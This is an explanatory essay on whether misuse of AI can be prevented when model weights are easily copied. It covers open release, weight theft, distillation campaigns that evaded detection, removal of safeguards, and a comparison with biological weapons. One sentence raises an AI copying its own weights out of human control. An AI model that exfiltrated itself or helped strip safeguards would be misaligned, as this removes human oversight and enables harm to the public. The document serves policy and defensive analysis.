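# Copying dangerous AI capabilities and the feasibility of preventing misuse

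## Model weights, copies and the question of misuse

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or to work towards a biological weapon. AI companies try to prevent it by how they train their models, by setting rules about who may use them, and by filtering out dangerous requests. All of this is complicated by the fact that a model's abilities depend on a file, which anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost and run in many places, whereas a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practised skill each time someone makes one. How far that difference limits prevention became a practical question in 2026, when companies published downloadable models with considerable hacking ability within months of a leading developer deciding to keep such ability from the public.

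### Weights and what it takes to run them

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of calculations. The model's weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, the model processes a very large number of examples, and software keeps adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, describes the weights as the values a model has learned in order to meet its developer's objective. A skill such as finding faults in software is not stored as a separate entry that someone could look up and delete.

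Leading AI models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. They cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to *Kimi K3*, the company's description accompanying the model. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computers, measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes. That fits on a single two-terabyte drive and downloads in about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

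A drive can store the model, but to produce answers at a useful speed, the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips called GPUs, and a large model needs many of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a program for running AI models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 chips. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100 chips, which are older again, at a rental price of $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Few people would pay that out of curiosity, though a company or a criminal group could. Many models need far less hardware. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

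### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps, so other people can use it only by sending requests to a service over the internet and receiving the output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models at all. Chat applications come next, followed by interfaces through which other software can send requests, and then services that let customers adjust a model for their own needs. Models with downloadable weights are more open still, and the most open are those whose developers also publish the training data and code without restrictions on use. Most models that people call "open source" don't reach that last level, because their developers release the weights but keep the data and training code.

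Both open and closed models can be hosted, meaning that an organisation, called the provider, runs the model on its own computers for others to use over the internet. Moonshot AI hosts Kimi K3 and also publishes its weights. Any checks Moonshot AI applies to its hosted service do not apply to users who download the weights.

NTIA describes three main consequences of publishing weights. Other people can change the model in ways its developer never intended, usually with much less money and expertise than training one from scratch requires. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, because deleting it from a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also cannot see what users do with the model on their own machines. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were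 used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

The same features explain why many researchers and companies want open weights. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' data to anyone else. Developers with little money can adapt a model to a minority language, and outside researchers can examine it for flaws more closely than a hosted service would allow. Bengio and colleagues write that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

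### Misuse and dual-use capabilities

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents. The size of the risk depends on the probability and severity of the harm. The guideline covers only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Bengio and colleagues caution that measuring marginal risk one release at a time has a weakness, since many small increases can add up to a large one. A related term, uplift, describes how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help, such as a search engine.

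A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Hacking is the clearest example. According to the research group Epoch AI, an attacker must be able to find a weakness in a piece of software and develop an exploit, which uses that weakness to make the software do something unauthorised. Defenders look for the same weaknesses to repair them, and often build exploits to learn how serious they are. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave selected organisations access to its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for this defensive work. The model had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

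In biology, too, a virologist developing a vaccine uses some of the same knowledge about how a virus spreads as a person who wants to start an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Unlike a hacker, who can do nearly all of the work on a computer, the maker of a biological weapon also has to succeed in a laboratory.

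A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Dual use means that a safeguard that blocks an attacker may also block a security engineer with the same question. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They accept that restricting a capability may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, but still favour restriction where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the capability can be restricted in a targeted way.

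### Three places to stop misuse

Developers and providers can act against misuse through training, access controls, and the filters and monitoring that each provider runs. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's survey of possible measures lists all three, along with broader steps such as releasing a model in stages or abandoning its development.

Data filtering removes dangerous material from a model's training data. If it succeeds, the model never learns that material. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but its weights may still contain the knowledge needed to carry them out.

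Access control limits who can use a capability. Under vetted access, the developer may keep the weights on guarded computers and admit only users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's scheme for hacking capabilities, the Cyber Verification Program. Approved organisations work with reduced safeguards so that the filters interrupt their legitimate work less often.

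The provider's safeguards operate while people use the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical provider with a full set of them. One automatic classifier screens each request before it reaches the model, and another reviews the request and the answer together. Both block and record whatever they classify as harmful. The provider bans users who persist, uses identity checks to make it hard for them to open new accounts, and in the worst cases has staff report them to the authorities. It also updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours to close gaps that users have found.

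In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind treats the security of the weights as a condition for the other safeguards, because an outsider who obtained the weights could often remove those safeguards by further training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who has access to the model, and a provider can monitor only the people who choose to use its service. Some developers publish filters with the weights, but users can trivially disable them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Only the effects of training are present in every copy of the weights.

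### The argument that prevention fails

From these facts one can build an argument that no combination of safeguards will hold for ever. Parts of it are common in the literature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes preventing the use of powerful weights as "very challenging" once malicious actors or the public have them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns against relying on prevention alone after weights become public. In full, the argument has five premises:

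1. A file can hold a dangerous capability, and copying the file costs almost nothing.
2. Whoever holds a copy can run it unseen.
3. A holder can remove the safeguards from a copy.
4. Misuse is therefore prevented only if every holder keeps the safeguards on.
5. Among many holders, some will not.

According to this argument, prevention eventually fails. The argument concerns copying by people; an AI system that copied its own weights to another computer would raise a separate problem, the loss of human control over AI.

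The argument depends largely on the number of holders. If each of *n* holders independently keeps the safeguards on with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do so is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 99%, the chance that every copy stays safeguarded is about 90% with ten holders, about 37% with 100, and below 1% with 500. The calculation does not estimate when a failure would occur or how much harm would follow.

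Each premise could turn out to be false, and the conditions under which it would be differ from case to case.

Easy copying would matter little if a dangerous capability depended mainly on things outside the copied file. Models often work with additional software that gives them tools and organises long tasks, and a harmful project may also require tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. If an attacker mostly needed these, the file would account for only a small part of the danger. Easy copying would also matter little if developers kept dangerous models closed and no outsider ever obtained a first copy, whether by theft, by leak or by training a similar model.

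Secret use of a model would be impossible only if running it required something that other people could observe or refuse to supply. A model's size might create such a requirement. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose owners could in principle check their customers. Another possibility, proposed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, is a model that runs only on specific hardware, so that leaked weights would be of little use to anyone without it.

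The premise about removing safeguards would fail if undoing them took at least as much effort as starting from scratch, even for someone who holds the weights. This effort is called tamper resistance, and researchers are working on models that resist harmful retraining. Data filtering might achieve the same result, because a filtered model has no hidden ability to uncover, and a person who holds it would have to teach it the missing material. The UK AI Security Institute rates training data curation among the most important techniques for open-weight models.

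Even if someone removed every safeguard from a copy of a model, barriers outside the model might still prevent harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse Chain, the series of steps that lead from a capability to damage, which an intervention at any necessary step can break. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that public harm often requires physical infrastructure or a means of distribution, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a developer does to the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and the owner of a computer system can fix a weakness before an attacker reaches it. If such barriers were reliable enough, preventing misuse would not require everyone who holds a copy to cooperate.

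The last premise would fail if the holders were few and carefully chosen, or if they all answered to an authority able to enforce the same rules. Their decisions would then no longer be independent, and *pⁿ* would overstate the danger. The premise would also fail if the only people who wanted to remove safeguards lacked the ability to do so. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to have neither the skill nor the incentive, but they remain concerned about highly motivated malicious actors, and the argument holds if even one of those actors succeeds.

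## How an AI capability spreads from one site to many

The argument that prevention fails grows stronger as more people hold a dangerous model. A capability that exists at only one company can reach others in four ways. The company can publish the weights or someone can steal them, and in both cases others get the complete model. A competitor can use distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers, to copy part of what the original can do. Another developer can also reach the same capability independently, with its own chips, data and staff, and may take nothing from the original except ideas.

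### Open release

Open release is the cheapest way for a recipient to get a model, because they pay only for the download and storage. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of the larger GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. This would let selected security partners test the model, which had become much better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

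The main barriers to open release are the developer's own decision and any export rules that apply to the model. A short delay gives defenders time to prepare but does not reduce how many people can eventually obtain the weights. A developer that keeps its weights closed also cannot stop a rival from publishing a model that is nearly as good. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an index of nine tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Claude Opus 5, a closed model, scored 63. Withholding GLM-5.3 would therefore have made little difference to the general ability of the models available for download. It would have made more difference to hacking, because GLM-5.3 was considerably better than Kimi K3 at exploiting security weaknesses.

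### Theft of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why closed weights are attractive to thieves. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who obtains the weights avoids these costs and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that determines how the weights work together, to use the model. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because the architecture takes up far less space and more employees need to know it. A thief might also be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

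Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, which makes stealing them difficult but possible. At one gigabit per second, four terabytes take about nine hours to copy. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take 37 days, giving security staff much longer to notice it. RAND adds that most people and programs that use a model never need to read all the weights, so a developer can give them an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. Thefts of this size do happen. Toner told the senators that hackers had recently taken four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US developers.

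RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading hacking organisations. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for protecting models against tampering, includes many foreign intelligence agencies in this group.
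- **SL5:** operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Most leading developers are probably well short of SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most had roughly completed SL2 and were working towards SL3, while a few might have started on SL4. This is one person's judgement, since companies do not publish their levels. Anthropic's stated aims suggest a similar range. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's ASL-3 security standard, which covers criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that devise new methods of attack. Bengio and colleagues report that some other developers have made no public security commitments.

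Reaching SL5 would require new security measures as well as more spending on familiar ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which a specialist organisation wrote with AI developers and government partners, acknowledges that some of its requirements differ significantly from current practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in the field.

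Despite these weaknesses, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. But RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and possibly a second, of a model among the best of its day. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

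The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that weights are safe, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Such a theft might add only one holder, but the number would rise much further if the thief published or sold the weights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an attacker could strip a stolen model of its safeguards and redistribute it at scale.

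### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one without access to the stronger model's weights. The developer sends the stronger model many requests, saves the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Toner explains that developers now often use distillation to generate training data. It can shorten or replace some stages of building a model, but it cannot reproduce a whole one. The developer still needs chips, staff and a reasonably good model to start from.

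Anthropic does not allow competitors to use Claude in this way, and does not offer it commercially in China. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request together with the model's answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, with these totals for five of them:

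| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Approximate average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

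These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. However, the two counts cover different periods, and better detection may explain part of the increase. SenseTime and MiniMax, the other two companies, obtained exchanges from resellers.

Anthropic detects distillation by looking for patterns that ordinary customers rarely produce. One request to analyse some data is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training material. Payment details, internet addresses and other records then help identify the company responsible. Detection did not keep the companies out for long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's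 release.

Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, because distillers most want the full reasoning. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers.

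Keeping a model away from the public has been more effective. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to general customers. Stronger safeguards on a public model had mixed results. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because its employees judged their safeguards weaker. The US agencies also report that Moonshot AI extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

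Experts disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. The US agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. However, the number of exchanges shows how much a company wanted the data, not how much the data improved its model. The agencies also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. Toner, who testified five months before the advisory, thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason for Chinese companies' progress and said its contribution was unclear from public information. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are presenting a widely accepted technique as theft and a security threat.

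Even a modest contribution from distillation could matter for misuse. Anthropic found in its experiments that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over across fields. If so, a provider that blocks every dangerous question can still pass on some of the ability to answer such questions. The original model's safeguards do not transfer, and the company that trains the new model decides whether to add its own.

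### Independent re-creation and chip controls

A developer that never queries the original model has to pay for all of its own training, but the price of matching an existing model falls quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing power in 2020. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of that.

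Secrecy about methods slows imitators less than secrecy about weights, partly because stealing a method doesn't require copying a large file. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some techniques that improve AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Toner notes that researchers often take this knowledge with them when they change employers.

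Published weights make re-creation even easier, because developers can start with a capable model and train it further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2, without changing the architecture. The extra training more than doubled the model's score on a test of exploiting software weaknesses, although the company had not aimed for so large a gain. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so other developers with enough skill and computing power could have started from the same model.

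Computing power is the hardest of these ingredients to obtain, which is why the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips. Stealing the chip designs would not help much, since the Taiwanese company TSMC owns the great majority of the factories able to make such chips, as Toner points out. A data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei has only 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

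Chinese companies have nonetheless published models that score only a few points below leading American ones on general tests. Some people conclude that chip controls do not work. Anthropic, which supports the controls, replies that this progress depends significantly on distillation, and that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Both claims could be partly right. The controls may have made it harder to develop new capabilities first but done much less to stop companies from matching existing ones, and a dangerous capability can be misused even if another company developed it first.

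### From copying a model to running it

Copying a model and running it require different amounts of resources. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, has 320 billion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the file is 320 gigabytes. At eight bits per byte, a connection of one gigabit per second transfers it in 320 × 8 = 2,560 seconds, or about 43 minutes. Many model files use less than one byte per parameter, and Kimi K3's uses little more than half a byte.

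Running the model takes enough GPU memory to hold all 320 gigabytes of its weights. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so four could hold the weights but would have no room for the text the model is working on. A server with eight is more realistic. Hyperstack's rental price for running Kimi K3 came to $2 an hour for each H100. At that rate, eight cost $16 an hour, $384 a day or about $11,500 for 30 days.

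A person could copy the file to a thousand drives for little more than the price of the drives, but would need 8,000 H100s to run all the copies at once, which would cost $16,000 an hour. Computing power therefore limits the scale of misuse more than whether it happens. A fraud operation that talks to hundreds of thousands of victims has to pay for every conversation, and a group attacking many companies at once has to pay for every attack. But an attack on one hospital's network, or advice to one person in a laboratory, might need only one server for a few days.

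This limit is also loosening. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But it describes AI chips as scarce, with prices in the tens of thousands of dollars each. Most of the new capacity will go to legitimate customers, and someone planning misuse has to compete with them on price.

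Smaller models reduce the need for rented chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and similarly found that the model size needed to reach a given mid-range score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

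Puri also estimated the computing power that an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted fraudulent emails, voice cloning and fake images or video, basing the size of these campaigns on past ones. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that US export controls do not cover, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign in the study. They would cost thousands of dollars second-hand. The ordinary business and research tasks that Puri examined for comparison, such as predicting the structure of proteins, needed more computing power than these campaigns, so controls strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work. The estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the campaigns, which Puri accepts is not fully proven. They also do not cover sophisticated hacking or biology, which may require much larger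 models.

### Who gains from cheaper computing

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how falling costs spread capabilities. A developer invests an amount *i* in training. Hardware prices determine how much computation the money buys, *b* = *h*(*i*), and the quality of the training methods determines what performance that computation yields, *q* = *a*(*b*). Performance is therefore *q* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). As chips become cheaper and methods improve, the same investment produces better performance.

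When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can achieve more with the same budget (the performance effect). Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train, and efficiency then improves tenfold. A developer with $10 million can now afford it, but a developer with $1 billion can train a model that would previously have cost $10 billion, so the larger developer is still ahead.

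On this account, dangerous capabilities will usually appear first among the largest spenders and reach others later. The leaders have also increased their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues see the interval before others catch up as a chance to warn governments and prepare defences. Publishing a model's weights can end that interval at once, because other developers then don't have to pay for training. Theft or distillation can shorten it.

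The leaders' advantage also matters less when performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Further investment brings almost no benefit, so smaller developers can catch up. Some harmful tasks may be similar. Once a widely available model can write a convincing fraudulent email, a better model elsewhere protects the recipient only if defenders can use it to detect or prevent the fraud. Pilz and colleagues expect defence to be especially difficult in some fields, such as biotechnology.

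Access to a capability can widen quickly as the price of using models falls. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but 3.23-fold on another. At the slower rate, the $1,000 task would cost about $96 after two years.

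These figures may not apply to misuse. Benchmark questions are usually short and have answers that a computer can check, whereas a criminal project may last for weeks and fail because of one mistake. Developers can also tune their models to do well on well-known tests, a problem that Puri acknowledges. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that led its index of capabilities.

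The model may also account for only a small part of the cost. If a project costs $100,000, including $1,000 for AI, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total by less than 1%. For a biological weapon, for example, most of the cost could be laboratory work, which does not become cheaper at the same rate. The saving could be much greater in hacking, where a model can do more of the work. An attacker can also try many times when the model is cheap to use, so a model that usually fails may be good enough if the attacker needs only one success.

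### Counting the sites

The number of sites that hold a particular open model is hard to estimate. Download figures count transfers, so a company that fetches the same file a hundred times adds a hundred to the total, while copies that people pass on privately add nothing. Businesses that host a model for customers are easier to find because they advertise. GLM-5.3 Flash was already popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and on other platforms before Z.ai revealed who had made it. A model on a private computer may leave no public trace. Epoch AI notes that billions of people have access to computers that could run some open model, but that figure is an upper limit on the number of possible sites and is little help in estimating how many exist.

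An exact count of holders is not essential, because a few hundred were enough to make a failure very likely in the earlier calculation. That calculation also treated each holder as acting separately, but one person who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered copy. Everyone who downloads that copy gets a model without safeguards, including people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves.

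## How biological threats differ

People copy an AI model before anyone misuses it, and each copy may give another person the means to do harm. In biology, three things can spread. Information spreads when scientists publish papers and genetic sequences. The means of production spread when more places have the materials, equipment and skill to make a dangerous agent, such as a virus or a toxin. After release, a contagious agent spreads by itself because it multiplies in the people or animals it infects.

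### Three kinds of spread

Biological information is as easy to copy as model weights and takes up much less space. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, so a text file of it is around 30 kilobytes, roughly 50 million times smaller than Kimi K3's weights. But someone with enough GPUs can have a working model the same day they receive the weights, while someone who receives a genome sequence needs a laboratory to turn it into a functioning virus.

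The means of production are much harder to copy. A second laboratory needs its own equipment and supplies, and its staff have to learn techniques that the first laboratory's notes only partly describe. Most of this effort goes into the first success at each site, because a laboratory with a live culture can usually grow more of it.

A contagious agent can keep spreading without further help from the attacker who released it. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, although real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid contact. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, contrasts engineered pathogens, which could spread around the world, with conventional weapons, whose effects stay local. Many biological agents are not contagious, however. Anthrax, for example, very rarely passes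 between people, so an attack with it harms mainly those exposed to the released material.

| | AI model weights | Biological information | Means of production | Contagious agent after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost per copy** | Download and storage | Almost nothing | Equipment, materials and staff at each site | Nothing for the attacker |
| **Skill per copy** | Little to copy, more to run | Little to copy, much to use | Months or years of practice | None |
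| **Visibility** | Private copies may leave no trace | Private copies may leave no trace | Purchases, premises and staff may attract attention | People fall ill, often after a delay |
| **Recall after release** | Impossible once others have downloaded it | Impossible once published | Police can seize equipment, but people keep their skills | Very difficult, though vaccines and quarantine can contain it |
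| **Who does the copying** | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the document | Each group that wants to produce the agent | The agent, in its hosts |

Copying before use mainly makes an attack more likely, because more people could carry one out, while copying after use increases the harm that one attack does. A contagious pathogen could therefore be more dangerous than a widely copied AI model, even if only a handful of people were able to make the pathogen. An AI model stored on a million computers does no harm just by being there. Someone has to decide to misuse it each time, unless the model acts without instructions.

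The differences in visibility and recall are matters of degree. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Recall has succeeded at least once, with smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Eradication took an effective vaccine and an intensive worldwide campaign of more than ten years, and the disease had already killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone.

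### Tacit knowledge and failed weapons programmes

If a lack of information were the main obstacle to biological weapons, the internet would have removed much of that obstacle before modern AI existed. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that the main obstacle is something else. She disputes the common belief that knowledge about these weapons passes easily from one group to another. She concludes from studies of past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, that even a group with the necessary information and experts can fail.

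Her explanation begins with tacit knowledge, such as the ability to recognise by eye that a culture is unhealthy. Newcomers usually acquire it by working beside someone who has it. Building a weapon also takes several kinds of expertise, so specialists have to learn from one another and combine their results. Poor management can prevent this, as can secrecy, because people who are not allowed to discuss their work cannot easily correct each other's mistakes. According to George Mason University (2024), which summarises her views, even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not translate easily into weapons expertise. New technologies, including AI, do not remove the barrier either, because using them well takes new expertise.

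Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the standard example of a group outside government that failed to make effective biological weapons. It had money, premises and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released material in and around Tokyo several times. Nobody is known to have died in these attacks. Scientists later examined samples of the anthrax and found that it was a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. The cult also made sarin, a chemical weapon, and used it to kill people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

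The Soviet programme had far greater resources than Aum's and, unlike Aum's, succeeded in producing weapons. It employed tens of thousands of people. But a weapon developed at one site was still hard to reproduce at another. Specialists at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, needed several years to produce an anthrax weapon, even though they had the written procedures and help from people who knew the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, describes the Soviet programme as a case of "failed integration" and the American one as scientific progress that ended in operational failure.

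Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and create a false sense of security. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examine earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they list the elements of a successful technical project, and argue that a language model can put each one into words.

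Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is an open-weight model. If the two researchers are right, some of the dangerous guidance has been on people's own computers since 2024.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence has gaps. Making an explosive is a chemical task, and a beginner who succeeds at it may still be unable to keep living cells healthy for weeks. They also assessed the models' answers without having novices follow them in a laboratory, and a reader may carry out accurate instructions incorrectly.

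The historical cases are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Only a few groups have tried to make biological weapons, and Aum's bad choice of strain was partly a mistake that better advice might have corrected. Since the 1980s, commentators have repeatedly warned that new technologies, from DNA synthesis to gene editing, would soon let amateurs make these weapons. The lack of a successful amateur attack counts against those warnings, but may partly reflect how few people wanted to try.

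Not every attack needs a large organisation. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. That scientist had worked on anthrax for many years, so the case is poor evidence about novices. It does suggest that one expert can avoid the coordination problems that troubled the large programmes. The record supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of how hard biological weapons have been to make, but it cannot show how much of the missing skill a patient and knowledgeable AI adviser could supply.

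### An experiment with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on that question comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory biology experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

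Participants had five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless and carried a fluorescent marker. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

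The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759). Across all participants, Hong and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups on any single task.

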